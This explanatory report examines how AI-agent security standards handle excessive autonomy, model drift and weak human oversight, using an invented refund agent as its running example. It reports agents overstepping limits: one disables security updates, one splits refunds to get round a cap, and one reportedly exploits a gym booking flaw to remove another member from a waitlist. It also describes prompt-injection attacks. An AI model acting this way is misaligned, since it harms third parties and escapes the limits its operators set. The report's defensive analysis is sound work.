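# Excessive autonomy, model drift and weak human oversight in security standards for AI agents

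## What AI agents are and how security standards work

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can look up an order, edit a file, send a message or move money, and then use the result to choose its next step.

Security standards are published security requirements or recommendations, ranging from statutes to voluntary checklists. Standards written for ordinary software assume that a system keeps to its design, stays the same until someone changes it, and has a person in charge. Each of these assumptions can fail for agents. An agent may have more freedom than its task needs (excessive autonomy), its behaviour may move away from what its owner tested (model drift), and its supervisors may be unable to follow it or stop it in time (weak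 human oversight).

In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent that handles 2,000 cases a day. It reads customer emails, looks up orders and calls a payment service. On a normal day it refunds 1,200 cases (60%), sends replacements in 500 (25%) and passes 300 to staff (15%). Of the refunds, 800 are for $50 or less and 400 are larger.

### Inside an agent

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term, or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control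 Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot reach an order database or a bank on its own. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It holds the instructions, memory and tools, and executes the actions the model selects. Memory keeps notes within a case or from one case to the next. Credentials are keys or tokens that prove to other systems, such as the payment service, that a request comes from this agent and is authorized.

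Suppose a customer emails a retailer to say that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. The email triggers a run. The scaffold combines the retailer's standing instructions, the email, any notes from memory and a description of each tool into one text. The model responds with a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The scaffold calls the order system under the agent's credential and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to produce a request for a $38 refund. The scaffold calls the payment service, which returns a confirmation, and the model drafts a reply to the customer.

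The model produces a payment request, and ordinary code either carries it out or refuses it, so the model never accesses the payment service directly. A spending limit in that code applies regardless of what the model produces, while a limit written into the model's instructions works only as long as the model follows them.

The loop also changes the consequences of a mistake. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) points out that many failures of a standalone model end with the output unless a person or another program acts on it. In an agent, the bad output becomes an action, the result of that action goes into the next round of text, and anything that reaches memory can influence later cases.

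### Attacks, and actions nobody asked for

The model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's email in the same run of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a customer might add a line to a complaint, in white letters on a white background, stating that head office has approved a full refund and that no return is needed.

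*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) separates direct injection, where the attacker types to the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies outside material that the agent processes, such as a web page or a file. The refund agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the customer is both the person it serves and a stranger whose text it has no reason to trust. The paper's real-world example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot from mid-2025. Emails containing engineered prompts could make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

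Agents also do harm without an attacker. In joint guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require reboots. Vague requests can have similar effects, and so can very long conversations in which the accumulated context gradually changes how the agent behaves. Chhabra and colleagues call these "unintentional" prompt injection, an unhelpful label because no one has injected a prompt.

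US officials have started to separate the two kinds of event. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed one category for attacks on AI, such as prompt injection, and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second includes specification gaming, where a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. Misuse differs from malfunction, however, because a model misused by a criminal is following its user's instructions. Five months later, NIST, NSA and CISA used the narrower term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed.

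A $400 refund caused by an injection and one the agent issued uninstructed may look identical in the retailer's payment records, but the retailer has to investigate them differently. After an injection, it looks for the planted text, other emails that contain it and whoever sent them. An uninstructed refund has no attacker behind it, so the retailer looks for a fault in the agent's goal, instructions, model or permissions. That fault will recur with honest customers. A cap on payments in the scaffold helps in both cases because it applies regardless of where a bad request came from. Steve Wilson makes a similar argument in an announcement by OWASP (2026), an open community that publishes free security guidance. Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of top language-model risks, says security must assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can reach.

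### Kinds of standard

People use "standard" for documents of very different force, the strongest being binding law. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop or use AI systems, though many of its duties for high-risk systems have yet to start. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the latest amendments, the duties for systems covered by the Act's Annex III begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

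A certifiable management system concerns the organisation more than the product. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, maintains and keeps improving its management of AI, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. ISO, the international standards body, describes it as the first international standard of its type. The auditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. An outline of it by the standards shop iTeh, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, lists surveillance audits after the first certificate and procedures for suspending or withdrawing one. A certificate is evidence of how a retailer manages AI in general, but weaker evidence of how one refund agent behaves.

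A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that someone can check is in place and working, and a control catalogue is a long list of controls. The best-known American catalogue is NIST's SP 800-53. Organisations choose the controls that suit their systems, and an "overlay" is a ready-made selection for one type of system. NIST has proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but as of 20 October 2026 its project page had a draft outline only for predictive AI.

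Some standards are more technical and list testable requirements. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP contains 191 requirements, each intended to be verifiable on its own. The standard sorts them into three levels, from a baseline for every AI system up to defences for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. A typical requirement reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule."

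Lists of top risks are meant to raise awareness and have no pass or fail criteria. OWASP (2025) released a top ten for agentic applications with input from more than 100 contributors. The 2026 edition of its language-model list ranks "Excessive Agency" third. For that edition, OWASP weighed the community's ranking against a large body of real incidents, which gives the order more support than expert opinion alone.

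Official guidance is advice from a public authority, and ignoring it has no legal consequence in itself. For example, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Using an agent to pay out refunds arguably departs from that advice.

A contract can make any of these documents binding. NIST's SP 800-171, a set of requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified US government information, applies to private companies through the contracts and agreements they sign. Similarly, a retailer could bind its agent's supplier to items from OWASP's checklist by copying them into their agreement. This is worth doing only if someone can tell whether the supplier has complied.

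### From advice to something an auditor can fail

The assessment manual for SP 800-171 shows how to write requirements that an assessor can settle. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, break each requirement into determination statements, sentences that an assessor can find to be true or not. One of their worked examples applies least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, to accounts with special powers. It yields three statements:

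- The organisation has defined which people or roles may hold privileged accounts.
- Only those people or roles hold them.
- The holders must use ordinary accounts for work that has nothing to do with security.

The list of permitted roles is an "organisation-defined parameter", a blank that each organisation fills in. To check the statements, the assessor can examine documents and settings (such as the list of privileged accounts), interview administrators, and test the mechanism by running it under set conditions and comparing the actual and expected results. Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". An assessor may also record "other than satisfied" when they cannot obtain enough information, so an organisation cannot pass by providing no evidence. The findings then become part of an assurance case, a body of evidence organised into an argument that a claim about the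 system is true.

Compare this with "agents should be monitored". As advice it is sound, and ASD's ACSC and its partners give a version of it. But a retailer that stored logs nobody ever opened could claim to comply, and an auditor would struggle to disagree. A version for the refund agent that someone could fail looks like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | A fault or an attack makes the agent issue wrong refunds in bulk before anyone notices. |
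| Control | The scaffold logs each refund with its case number, amount and time. If the agent issues more than 100 refunds in any 60 minutes, a named duty manager receives an alert within 5 minutes and can suspend the payment credential. |
| Test | On a test copy, the auditor pushes 101 refunds through in under an hour, times the alert and asks the duty manager to suspend the credential. The auditor then attempts one more refund, which must fail. |
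| Evidence | The timed test record, the setting that holds the threshold, the duty roster, and past alerts with a note of what the manager did about each. |

The retailer sets the threshold of 100 itself. If the agent works round the clock, 1,200 refunds a day come to 50 an hour, so the alert goes out at a little over twice the usual rate. A retailer that chose 1,000 would still meet the requirement as written but would catch almost nothing. OWASP's item on credentials has the same gap, since rotating them every ten years also follows "a defined schedule". A requirement that lets an organisation choose a value therefore also needs to make the organisation justify its choice.

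The alert in the table runs in ordinary code, so one successful test is decent evidence that it will work again. A requirement on the model's own conduct, such as ignoring instructions in customer emails, is harder to test. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that identical prompts can produce different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in the environment. One successful run therefore proves very little, so the auditor needs many runs and the standard has to state the acceptable failure rate.

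### The three risks, and how they compound

Excessive autonomy is more freedom to act without a person's approval than the task needs or the evidence about the agent justifies. It differs from excessive access. The refund agent needs access to the payment service to do its job, but whether it may send $900 through that service without approval is a separate question. A task can also need more freedom than the evidence justifies. The retailer may have a good business reason to automate the 400 larger refunds a day but have tested the agent only on small ones. The agent's freedom to issue the larger refunds is then excessive until tests on refunds of that size justify it.

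Model drift is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves or performs, compared with when its owner tested and approved it. It can happen even if the model itself stays the same, for example because customers write different emails, a supplier alters a tool, or notes build up in the agent's memory. Measuring drift requires a baseline, which is a record of how the approved version behaved. For the refund agent, the baseline could include the split of 60% refunds, 25% replacements and 15% passed to staff. Goal drift is a related problem on a shorter timescale, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned objective during a long task or over many sessions.

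Human oversight is the ability of named people to understand, approve, correct and stop what an agent does, in time for it to matter. Baek and colleagues emphasise that supervisors must keep the information and the authority to detect, constrain or end unsafe behaviour. Oversight is weak when either is missing. For example, a manager may have a detailed dashboard but no power to suspend the payment credential. In the retailer's case, staff handle 300 cases a day, and the other 1,700 are completed without human involvement.

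These problems make each other worse. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a procurement agent whose owner grants it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step in it is an ordinary administrative lapse.

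The refund agent could cause similar problems without an attacker. Suppose the retailer tests it in January and, based on the results, lets it issue refunds. By June, after a model update and a change in the mix of complaints, the agent refunds 200 cases a day that it would previously have passed to staff. It now issues 1,400 refunds a day (70%) and passes 100 cases to staff (5%). Its permission hasn't changed since January, but that permission is based on tests done before its behaviour changed. The alert doesn't go off, because 1,400 refunds a day is only about 58 an hour.

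The staff, meanwhile, see a third of the cases they saw before. They were the people most likely to notice something odd, but the agent decides which cases reach them, so the drift has reduced the oversight that should have caught it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, determine when an action needs human approval. For the retailer, that could mean a rule in the scaffold that sends certain refunds to a person regardless of the model's output.

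## How current standards describe the three risks

Many published rules apply to the refund agent. They overlap, vary in legal force, and use different terms for the same problems. Most cover excessive autonomy and human oversight, though not always by those names. Drift usually gets only a brief mention, and it remains unsettled whether an agent that goes wrong without an attacker is a security matter at all.

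### Legal force and dates

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among these standards, and it has no separate rules for agents. But according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act still covers agents because its definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many purposes, such as a large language model) are broad enough to include them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

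The Act's requirements depend on the agent's purpose. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the "high-risk" uses in Annex III. Refunds don't obviously fit any of these, so the Act's heavier duties, including Article 14 on human oversight, probably don't apply to the refund agent. The transparency rules do apply, because since 2 August 2026 they have covered agents meant to interact with people.

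If the retailer used the same software to sort job applications, the high-risk duties would apply too, but only from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment that postponed the Annex III duties came into force six days before they were due to start. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They cover agentic systems and human involvement, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

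*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), usually known as EN 304 223, is a voluntary European standard from ETSI, a standards body for telecoms and computing. Its 13 principles range from secure design to the disposal of old models and data, and a companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. The Estonian standards body's entry for the standard links it to no EU directive or regulation, so a company can't present it as ready-made proof of compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management standard, dates from December 2023, before most companies used AI agents.

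The American documents are voluntary for private companies, and most are unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework lists general security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile, a preliminary draft dated 16 December 2025, covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

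NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* should eventually be more specific, but the two overlays for agents still had no draft 14 months after NIST published the concept paper in August 2025. The newest American draft is SP 2400-102, released on 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), as it is titled, classifies attacks on AI and defines terms for them. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST, NSA and CISA have finished *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

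These titles mix "AI" and "super intelligence" because NIST did not change its older publications after the September order, so the profile keeps "AI". The overlay project changed its name on 20 October, and its acronym from COSAiS to COSIS. Its planned overlay for "predictive SI" would cover even an ordinary model that scores card payments for fraud. Anyone searching for American standards now has to try both terms.

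The remaining documents are advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. OWASP maintains two lists of top risks, one for agents, dated December 2025, and one for language-model applications, which it updated on 3 August (OWASP, 2026).

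### Names for excessive autonomy and weak oversight

OWASP includes excessive autonomy under the broader term "excessive agency", which also covers tools and permissions the agent doesn't need. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A supplier could remove the refund agent's unused ability to delete orders and truthfully report less excessive agency, even though the agent could still send $900 without approval.

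Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. A high rank therefore reflects both how often something happens and how much experts worry about it. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says these two measures agree more clearly for excessive agency than for any other risk. Zenity sells protection for agents and supports the project, so his view is hardly neutral.

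The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have no category for excessive autonomy. They sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs, or when someone steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices before launch, such as checking permissions only when the system starts.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly and agents that attackers manipulate.
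- Structural risks are failures that spread through connected agents and tools.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace what caused an action.

Too much autonomy can contribute to any of the five. The agencies treat it as something that amplifies other faults, which is reasonable as analysis but gives an auditor nothing to check. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), a paper for a public working session on the profile, suggests that organisations set "permitted levels of autonomy" for agents in their security policies, which is closer to something an auditor could check. Someone would then choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its access, and be able to justify that choice.

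EU law addresses autonomy mainly at the level of the model. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it poses "systemic risk", a legal label that gives the company behind the model extra risk-management duties. Those duties don't determine how much autonomy a retailer may give an agent built on the model.

Weak oversight also has several names, and they refer to different failures. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list "human-agent trust exploitation", in which a confident, polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. The Five Eyes agencies' accountability category concerns investigators who can't reconstruct a decision afterwards. NIST focuses on decision authority and wants organisations to define when a person must approve an action beforehand ("human-in-the-loop")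 and when a person can just watch and step in if needed ("human-on-the-loop"). Fixing one of these failures doesn't necessarily fix the others. A retailer's duty manager might have complete logs and clear authority over refunds, and still approve whatever the agent recommends.

| Document | Status and date | Words for the risks | Who is responsible | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile, with the May 2026 essay (NIST) | Voluntary; preliminary draft, December 2025 | Permitted levels of autonomy; human-in-the-loop; "goal drifting" in an open question | The organisation that uses the Framework | A definition of drift |
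| SP 800-53 overlays (NIST) | In development since August 2025 | None yet for agents | Not yet settled | Both agent overlays |
| SP 2400-102 (Hamin and co-authors) | Draft, November 2026 | Types of attack | Nobody, since it supplies vocabulary | Harm with no attacker |
| Key practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Voluntary, October 2026 | Control incident; near-miss | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate agents | Attacks, by definition |
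| Five Eyes guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Voluntary, 2026 | Five risk categories; goal drift and data drift | Developers, vendors and operators, by stage | A definition of drift |
| Agentic list (Sotiropoulos and colleagues) | Awareness list, December 2025 | Identity and privilege abuse; trust exploitation; rogue agents | Nobody in particular | An entry for drift |
| Language-model list (OWASP) | Awareness list, August 2026 | Excessive agency | Nobody in particular | Pass or fail criteria |
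| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Voluntary European standard, December 2025 | Human responsibility; monitoring of behaviour | Named parties for each principle | Definitions of agent, autonomy and drift |
| EU AI Act (European Commission) | Binding; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Level of autonomy (of models); human oversight | Providers and deployers | A category for agents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable, December 2023 | General terms for managing AI | The certified organisation | The conduct of a particular agent |
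| Singapore's framework | Voluntary, January 2026 | Limits set in advance; human accountability | Organisations that deploy agents, and their users | Binding duties |

Because the vocabularies differ, a supplier that reports against OWASP's list and a customer that audits against NIST's Framework have to translate terms before they can compare results. Participants at a January 2026 workshop on the profile raised the need for a consistent taxonomy, according to NIST's report. OWASP has since released a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. A crosswalk can match different names for the same risk, but if neither side has defined the risk, the definition will still be missing.

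### Who has to act

ETSI's standard assigns responsibility most clearly, because each principle indicates which parties are primarily responsible for carrying it out. One company can hold several roles. The retailer that operates the refund agent, for example, is also a developer if its own staff wrote the scaffold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the work by stage, giving design advice to developers and advice on daily operation to vendors and operators. The AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which places a system on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it.

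All of these schemes run into difficulty when one party makes a change and another has to notice its effects. If the supplier updates the model behind the refund agent overnight, it never sees the resulting refunds, and the retailer, which does, may not know about the update. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users as future work.

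The October key practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents, so the retailer has to decide whether to follow them. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. One of the ten practices covers coordination with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so a company harmed by somebody else's agent can't insist on it.

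### Separate rules for agents, or the same rules for all AI

NIST has had to choose in public. The draft profile drew more than 1,400 comments, and those on agents pulled in different directions. Some people wanted a new section on agent security, some wanted agent examples added to the existing guidance, and others wanted changes only in selected places. In May 2026 NIST put forward three ways to respond:

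- A separate section would gather the problems peculiar to agents, such as hijacked goals, insecure access to tools and the difficulty of supervision.
- A rewrite would make agents a theme in every part of the profile.
- Selected additions would put agent material only under the outcomes where agents raise distinctive problems.

NIST prefers to make selected additions to the profile. It thinks organisations would find a separate section harder to apply alongside the rest of the profile, and that a full rewrite would give agents too much weight compared with other kinds of AI. Readers also liked the existing structure, and selected additions keep it "technology-neutral", meaning that NIST singles out one type of AI only where this is useful.

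The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners reach a similar conclusion. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, exposed to many of the same threats, and that organisations should manage them within their existing security frameworks. That way they can use proven methods and avoid running two parallel systems of governance. The European Commission points out that people use "AI agent" inconsistently and that the distinction between agents and other AI is still changing. If a rule applied only to agents, suppliers could argue that their product wasn't one. General rules may also stay useful for longer. NIST says the stability of the profile over time was among the themes of the January workshop.

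OWASP instead wrote a separate list of ten risks for agents. Its language-model list already had an entry on excessive agency, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that they felt a need to go deeper. Several of the new entries, such as spoofed messages between agents and failures that cascade from one agent to the next, would be hard to fit into a list about single models. Singapore also chose to write a dedicated framework. Even the Five Eyes agencies, who favour existing frameworks, concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents and that existing threat lists may miss some attacks unique to agents.

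The documents disagree less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. An outcome such as "only authorised users have access" can cover people, ordinary programs and agents, while a test of whether the refund agent respects a $50 limit has to be specific to agents. NIST's plans follow this division, with a neutral profile and separate overlays for agents. Until those overlays are published, an organisation that follows the neutral approach has the general outcomes without the specific controls that should make them testable.

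The neutral approach also suits some risks better than others. NIST illustrated its options with a part of the Framework on managing identities and credentials, where the approach works well because an agent can have an account and a credential much as an employee can. Existing rules on change fit drift less well, because they usually take effect when somebody alters a system, and drift can begin without any alteration.

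### Does unintended behaviour belong in a security standard?

Security specialists traditionally protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and NIST's planned overlays have the same scope. Suppose the refund agent misreads a complaint and pays an honest customer $400 too much. Nobody has stolen data, the payment record is accurate and every system is still running. By the traditional test, this is a costly mistake but not a security failure, and the retailer already has finance staff who deal with mistaken payments.

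These documents exclude accidents through their scope and rarely argue for doing so. SP 2400-102 organises its taxonomy partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and an accident has none of these. There is a sensible reason for such limits. If every wrong output counted as a security incident, the security team would spend its days on ordinary errors and might miss an attack among them. The team may also be badly placed to judge some errors, such as whether an agent gave a customer a fair refund.

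The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put unintended behaviour and malicious manipulation in the same category. Their example of an agent that disables security updates to keep a system running supports this grouping. No attacker is involved, but the system ends up open to attack, which is a security failure. OWASP also includes harm without attackers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use "rogue agents" for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and the 2026 language-model list has an entry for misinformation, which can result from just an ambiguous prompt.

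The definition of a "control incident" by NIST, NSA and CISA makes the boundary more precise. It has three parts:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed those actions.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

The agencies exclude actions that result from prompt injection or a sabotaged model. They count these actions as "instructed" because an adversary gave the instruction. They also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

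Under the US legal definition, a cybersecurity incident is an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates laws, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The agencies distinguish this from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem rather than a system or its information being the target. One event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to. A control incident can also fall outside computing, as when an agent moves machinery or makes payments without authorisation.

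If the refund agent makes a $400 payment because of hidden text in an email, that is an attack, so it can't be a control incident. If the agent splits the same refund into eight payments to get around the retailer's $50 limit, and nobody suggested it, that probably is a control incident, provided the retailer considers it significant. The simple misreading is harder to classify. If the retailer allowed refunds of that size and the agent only got the facts wrong, it broke no limit, so the error probably isn't a control incident.

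This is a reasonable way to settle the dispute. Security teams handle uninstructed behaviour when it breaks a limit or escapes supervision, and ordinary errors stay with the people who already handle them. The arrangement depends on the operator setting limits, because if a retailer imposed few restrictions, its agent would have little to violate and the retailer could record very few control incidents.

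Excluding attacks is more awkward in practice because it requires knowing the cause, which payment records alone may not reveal. If separate teams handled the two kinds of incident, each could wait for the other. It seems safer to handle both kinds together and label each incident once its cause is clear. American practice appears to be moving toward joint handling. The report NIST announced in November covers attacks on AI systems together with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents.

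### Drift has the thinnest definition

Excessive autonomy and weak human oversight have working descriptions, but most of these documents have nothing comparable for drift. OWASP breaks excessive agency down into causes, and the May essay treats autonomy as a level that an organisation sets. Oversight is vaguer, but an auditor can check whether a named person had to approve a given action.

NIST mentions "goal drifting" once in its essay, as an example in a question to the public about what agents add to existing risks. Under the security measures it suggests there, organisations would regularly review an agent's permissions but revalidate its behaviour only after an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to audit identities and privileges for drift, watch for "data drift", and check for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's current objectives with approved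 ones, but they don't define any of the three terms. The check on objectives would also have missed the change in the refund agent's decisions between January and June, because its objective stayed the same.

ETSI has a principle on monitoring a system's behaviour, but the September 2025 draft of its standard doesn't define drift. The closest entry to drift in OWASP's agentic list is memory and context poisoning, in which planted material changes an agent's behaviour long after the first contact. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present it as an attack, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes because of a model update or a new mix of complaints.

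Current guidance partly addresses drift. NIST suggests monitoring for actions "outside normal operating patterns", and the Five Eyes agencies recommend alerts that use behavioural baselines. But this kind of monitoring is best at catching sudden departures, and slow drift changes what counts as normal. If a retailer recalculated its baseline every month, each small increase in refunds would become part of the baseline for the next month.

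The refund agent's drift also does not clearly fit either of the two American definitions. Staff see far fewer cases in June than in January, but no adversary is involved, nobody has gained unauthorized access, and the agent had permission for every refund it made. The drift is therefore not a cybersecurity incident on any ordinary reading. It is a control incident only if the retailer can show that the agent compromised a policy or a safeguard, and the retailer never wrote down how many cases its staff should see. The retailer could argue that sending about 300 cases a day to staff was an implicit policy, which the definition by NIST, NSA and CISA allows for, but it would need a record of how the agent behaved in January.

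## Setting and enforcing limits on what an agent may do

In June, the retailer could not show that its agent had broken a policy, because the retailer had never written the policy down. Written limits let an operator check whether an agent's actions comply. Ordinary software must also enforce these limits by refusing any request from the model that breaks them.

### Three causes of excessive agency

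OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An agent has excessive functionality when its tools can do things its task doesn't require. It has excessive permissions when its account on another system allows more than the task requires. It has excessive autonomy when it carries out high-impact actions without independent verification or approval.

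OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. Its developer chose a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with instructions planted in it, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. There is a separate fix for each cause:

- For functionality, the developer switches to a tool that can only read mail.
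- For permissions, the assistant connects to the mail service with a read-only credential.
- For autonomy, the user reviews every draft and presses "send".

Any of these would have stopped the attack, but a different person has to make each change. A developer picks the tool, whoever runs the mail service controls the credential, and the user does the reviewing. Restricting the tool or the credential was an option only because the assistant never needed to send mail. If its job included answering messages, it would need both the function and the permission to send, and the only fix left would be to limit its autonomy through user review.

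The refund agent could have all three faults. Its payment tool might include a function for changing a customer's bank details, its credential might give it access to every customer's order history, and it might pay out $900 without anyone's approval. The retailer can delete the function and narrow the credential, but it can't remove the power to issue refunds, because the agent needs it to do its job.

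Some security vocabulary leaves out autonomy. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "excessive agency" as another name for running at a higher privilege level than necessary. Its note mentions excessive functionality and permissions but not excessive autonomy. OWASP's later list for agents includes the term "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting only the minimum autonomy needed for "safe, bounded tasks".

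### Why least privilege is not enough

In August 2026 an Australian news story showed how much an agent can do from an ordinary customer's account. A man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. According to Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the gym's booking interface did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person in first place, removing them from the list and moving Andrew up to third. When Andrew asked it to reverse the change, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

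The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice that treats the case as specification gaming because the agent pursued the user's goal in a way the user had not approved. The notice relies on the ABC News report and includes no independent investigation. The gym's software supplier declined to discuss specific security matters, so the public account of what the agent did comes mostly from the user's side.

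Least privilege would have done little to help Andrew. The agent needed a gym account to manage his bookings, and cancelling a class is normal for a booking assistant. The excessive permission was in the gym's software, which let any account cancel anybody's place, and Andrew could not correct it. He could have required the agent to ask before changing anything. He had asked it a question, which a read-only agent could have answered, even with the flaw in the gym's software, without changing the list.

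The gym could also have stopped this action by checking that each cancellation came from the person who held the booking. OWASP recommends putting this kind of check in the system that receives the request, rather than relying on a model to decide what it may do. Each protection helps when the other is missing, since Andrew can't know which websites lack these checks and the gym can't know which members have sent an agent.

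Narrow access still prevents many harmful actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has write access across every company device. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Without write access to the logs, the agent could not have changed them, however it interpreted the request.

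Reducing access can't stop a retailer's agent from paying an honest customer $400 for a $40 fault, because the agent needs the same access to issue the correct refund. The retailer has to limit which refunds the agent may issue by itself.

### Sorting actions into tiers

OWASP's *General controls* lists "oversight tiers" and "prohibited autonomous actions" among the boundaries that an organisation's AI programme should set. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Neither source provides a worked method, but it isn't hard to build one.

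The retailer begins by listing every action the agent could take. The list should come from the tool definitions and the credential's real permissions, because the agent's written instructions cover only the actions its designer had in mind. A list for Andrew's agent based on the buttons in the gym's app would have missed its ability to cancel other people's places. One tool may need several entries, since a $20 refund and a $2,000 refund use the same function but have very different consequences.

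The retailer then rates each action on impact, reversibility and reach. Impact is the harm from one plausible mistake. Reversibility depends on who could undo the action, how quickly and at what cost. Reach is the number of people, records or systems the action can affect, including outsiders who never agreed to deal with an agent. The likelihood of a mistake matters too, but nobody can estimate it well for a new agent. It is more useful later, when the retailer has results and is considering moving an action to another tier.

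Each action is rated as automatic, needing approval or forbidden. A sensible rule is to make an action automatic only if the retailer could tolerate the loss from a mistake that was never reversed. An action is forbidden if the agent has no need to take it, or if its worst outcome is too serious to depend on one approver's attention. Staff can still take forbidden actions themselves. Any action missing from the list is forbidden until somebody rates it.

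| Action | Impact of one mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | Reach | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order in the current case | Low | Nothing to undo | One customer | Automatic |
| Send a replacement | Low | Until dispatch | One customer | Automatic, once per order |
| Refund up to $50 | Low | Rarely | One customer, but many if repeated | Automatic, at most 200 an hour |
| Refund above $50 and up to $500 | Moderate | Rarely | One customer | Approval needed |
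| Refund above $500 | High | Rarely | One customer | Forbidden |
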